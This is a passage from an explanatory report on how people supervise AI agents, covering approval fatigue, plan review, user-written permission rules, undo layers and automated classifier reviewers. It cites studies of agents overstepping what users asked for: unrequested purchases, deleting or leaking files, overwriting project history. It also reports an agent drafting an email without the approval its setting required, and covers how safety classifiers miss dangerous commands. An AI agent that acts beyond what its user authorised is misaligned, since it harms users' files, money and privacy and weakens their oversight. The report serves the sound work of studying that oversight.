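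According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

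Part of the explanation may be that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone who assumes a test environment is disposable has little reason to refuse a command that would wreck it. People probably check more carefully when a command could delete their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for many users.

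People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US adults who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The agent proposed 18 actions: 11 that the day's goals required and seven that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked an average of 59.6% of the overreach and let through an average of 94.1% of the required actions.

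Differences in study design may explain why the figure was 60% in one study and 14% in the other. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action, including the recipient or the amount, whereas the testers saw shell commands. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. People who see a bad request every few minutes have reason to keep looking, and they would probably catch a smaller share if only 2% of requests were bad.

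By the checking rule, if 2% of actions are wrong and each error wastes 100 minutes, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves about 16 seconds per prompt on average. A review is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. If they could still catch 60% of errors when only 2% of actions were wrong, their reviews would save time overall as long as each error wasted more than about 11 minutes.

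### Trust, fatigue or convenience

Someone who turns on auto-approval may trust the agent, be tired of the prompts, or want the job done sooner, and a usage log looks the same in all three cases.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

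Their answers give some support to each explanation. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had proved reliable, which looks like trust. Fatigue probably accounts for some of the 42.1% who sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning, though that answer also covered lack of time and too much information. One interviewee cited convenience, saying that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with a three-hour deadline, he would have the agent generate the code, test it and ship it without reading anything.

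The answers also suggest that people sensibly check less when a mistake can do less damage, a fourth explanation that doesn't depend on trust or tiredness. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, and 82.2% of those surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment.

When software learns from its user's past decisions, it matters why the user made them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a student clicks "yes" on 40 emails during a busy week, an adaptive agent might stop asking for her approval, even though she was only trying to get through the week.

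Complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, differs from approval fatigue in that it can occur without any prompts. A user can start an agent on a long job, turn to her own work and forget to check on it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

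Showing fewer prompts may therefore reduce fatigue but make complacency worse, because each prompt gives the user a chance to look. Checking less is not always complacent, however. If the share of an agent's actions that are wrong falls from 2% to 0.5%, the attentive check in the first example prevents only 0.4 minutes of loss, and the student is right to drop it. She is complacent if she also stops checking actions whose possible losses still justify the time.

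An experiment could vary one factor at a time to test why people approve an agent's requests without checking them carefully. If fatigue is the cause, people should catch more errors when the same agent sends fewer requests. If trust is the cause, they should check more carefully after seeing the agent make a mistake. If convenience is the main reason, they should check less carefully as a deadline approaches, even when they get few requests and don't trust the agent.

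### When the prompt doesn't show the problem

Some bad approvals have nothing to do with the user's motives. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. (In "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once", the agent runs without asking.) User review contributed to 105 of the cases. Auto-approval was a cause in 80, and prompts that told the user too little in 31.

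The second number limits what better attention can achieve. A request to run a Python script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code inside the script. Even a rested, careful user would probably approve it. Here d is low because the prompt shows the command but not its effects on the user's files.

The 80 cases of auto-approval don't establish that it raises the risk. They make up 28% of the reports, and full auto-approval accounted for between 20% and just over 40% of sessions in Anthropic's data. The figures cover different products and periods, so they can't be compared closely, but auto-approval would appear in a similar share of reports even if it made no difference. Zhong and colleagues link auto-approval to decision fatigue, which is plausible, although public complaints about lost files seldom include a reliable account of why the user had turned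 the prompts off.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can also show the user a plan for the whole task and ask for approval once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, according to ITmedia. They evidently give plans more thought, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how many more errors they catch, because users might also reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach. A single command seldom leaves much room for preference.

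The checking rule shows when it is better to review a plan. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of an error that wastes 100 minutes. Without checks, the expected loss is 40 minutes.

| Check | Share of errors caught | Loss prevented | Time spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step, attentively | 80% | 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Each step, inattentively | 30% | 12 minutes | 20 minutes | −8 minutes |
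| The plan, if it reveals half the errors | 50% | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The plan, if it reveals a quarter of them | 25% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Reviewing the plan works best if it reveals at least half of the errors. It reveals fewer when the agent makes mistakes during execution. For example, "Remove the old project folders" may be a good step in a plan, but the agent may still remove the wrong folders. Some of the Reddit users in Mittal and colleagues' collection had approved a plan and then watched the agent do something else.

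He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this way of working in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). In a simulation, 248 participants used language model agents for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The researchers varied how much users took part in planning and execution. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But people could wrongly trust a plan that merely looked plausible, so approving a plan is a poor reason to stop watching the agent.

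One compromise is for the agent to pause for confirmation at a few chosen points. An early error can carry through every later step and force the user to start again, so catching it sooner saves more work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmations to a single one at the end, though this preference doesn't show that people use them well.

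### Rules written in advance

Users can avoid repeated decisions by setting standing rules. A second group in Yan's experiment, 35 people, first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then supervised the same 18 actions as everyone else.

The group using rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, while people who approved every action blocked 59.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32).

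Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Approving something outside the original task isn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every step agreed to it, perhaps because it seemed like a good idea. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 61% and 32%, so it can't explain the gap between them.

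The selection of prompts can't explain the lower blocking rate either. People who chose "never" for some kinds of action saw no prompts for them, which would leave more permissive users to answer the remaining prompts. But the overall blocking rate includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still lower. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already done their part. Yan did not test this, and ratings of control were high in all the groups.

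Yan assigned only the first participants at random, and later recruited more for the rules group alone. The gap among those first participants was similar, at 25 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. The session was also simulated and took about 11 minutes, so nobody lost real money or had time to improve their rules.

The time savings were modest too. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

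A firm rule would have helped most with private information. No task that day required the agent to read private messages or bank transactions, so "never" would have blocked that overreach without interfering with any task. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. For example, the student could let OpenClaw email her study group freely but require it to ask before writing to a professor.

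### Willingness to let agents spend and send

Yan's rules also suggest what people would let an agent do in their name. Of the 35 people, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, and 31 chose it for sending or publishing information. Very few wanted to forbid these actions or let the agent take them without asking. Similarly, the Virginia Tech students wanted to approve an email before it was sent.

When the agent asked for permission, people gave it more readily than a wish to be asked might suggest. In the rules group, 19 of the 31 people asked about the lounge pass bought it, and 15 of 31 let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who says she would let an agent shop as long as it asks first may therefore end up with purchases she never requested.

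Practitioners sounded much stricter in Salerno and colleagues' survey, where 58.9% said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information, and 61.7% said the same of sensitive data. But they were thinking about coding tools, which rarely need their email, so they had little to lose by refusing. In Yan's simulated day, 17 of the 23 people in the rules group who received a request to read private messages agreed to it.

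Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios mixed advice with action, so their figures are little help here. A more useful survey question would specify the step at which the agent stops, the amount at stake and whether the user could cancel afterwards.

Users who want to approve an agent's actions also depend on the product to ask them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", they watched it create an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had decided that approval was unnecessary. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". A draft does little harm, but a user who believes she approves every step is supervising the agent less than she thinks. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make people choose between constant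 requests and automated reviewers they can neither inspect nor control.

### Undo and automated review

If people approve most of what they see, reducing the harm from a wrong action may help more than asking for approval again. An undo option does this, but it is often missing when people need it. In Zhong and colleagues' study, among reports where recoverability was known, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair.

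Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse them. The designers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects and 112 routine tasks. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On the routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual safeguards, and users had to respond less. No file system can take back a leaked password or an email that the recipient has read, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

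An automated reviewer instead lowers p by blocking some wrong actions before they reach the user. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. An automated reviewer has trouble judging what the user has authorised for the same reason the agent does.

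Figures from real use also favour the classifier. Anthropic rescored sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. ITmedia reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model scored them.

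In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%. Reviewers this inattentive would add almost no protection beyond what the classifier already provides.

Having a careful person check an agent's actions could still be worthwhile, even after a classifier has screened them. If 2% of actions are wrong and the classifier misses between 11% and 17% of those errors, a one-minute check of each action that catches 80% of the missed errors saves time overall when an error would waste more than about six to nine and a half hours. Few mistaken file edits would waste that much time, but mistaken changes to a live database easily can, and Anthropic still advises users to review database changes themselves.
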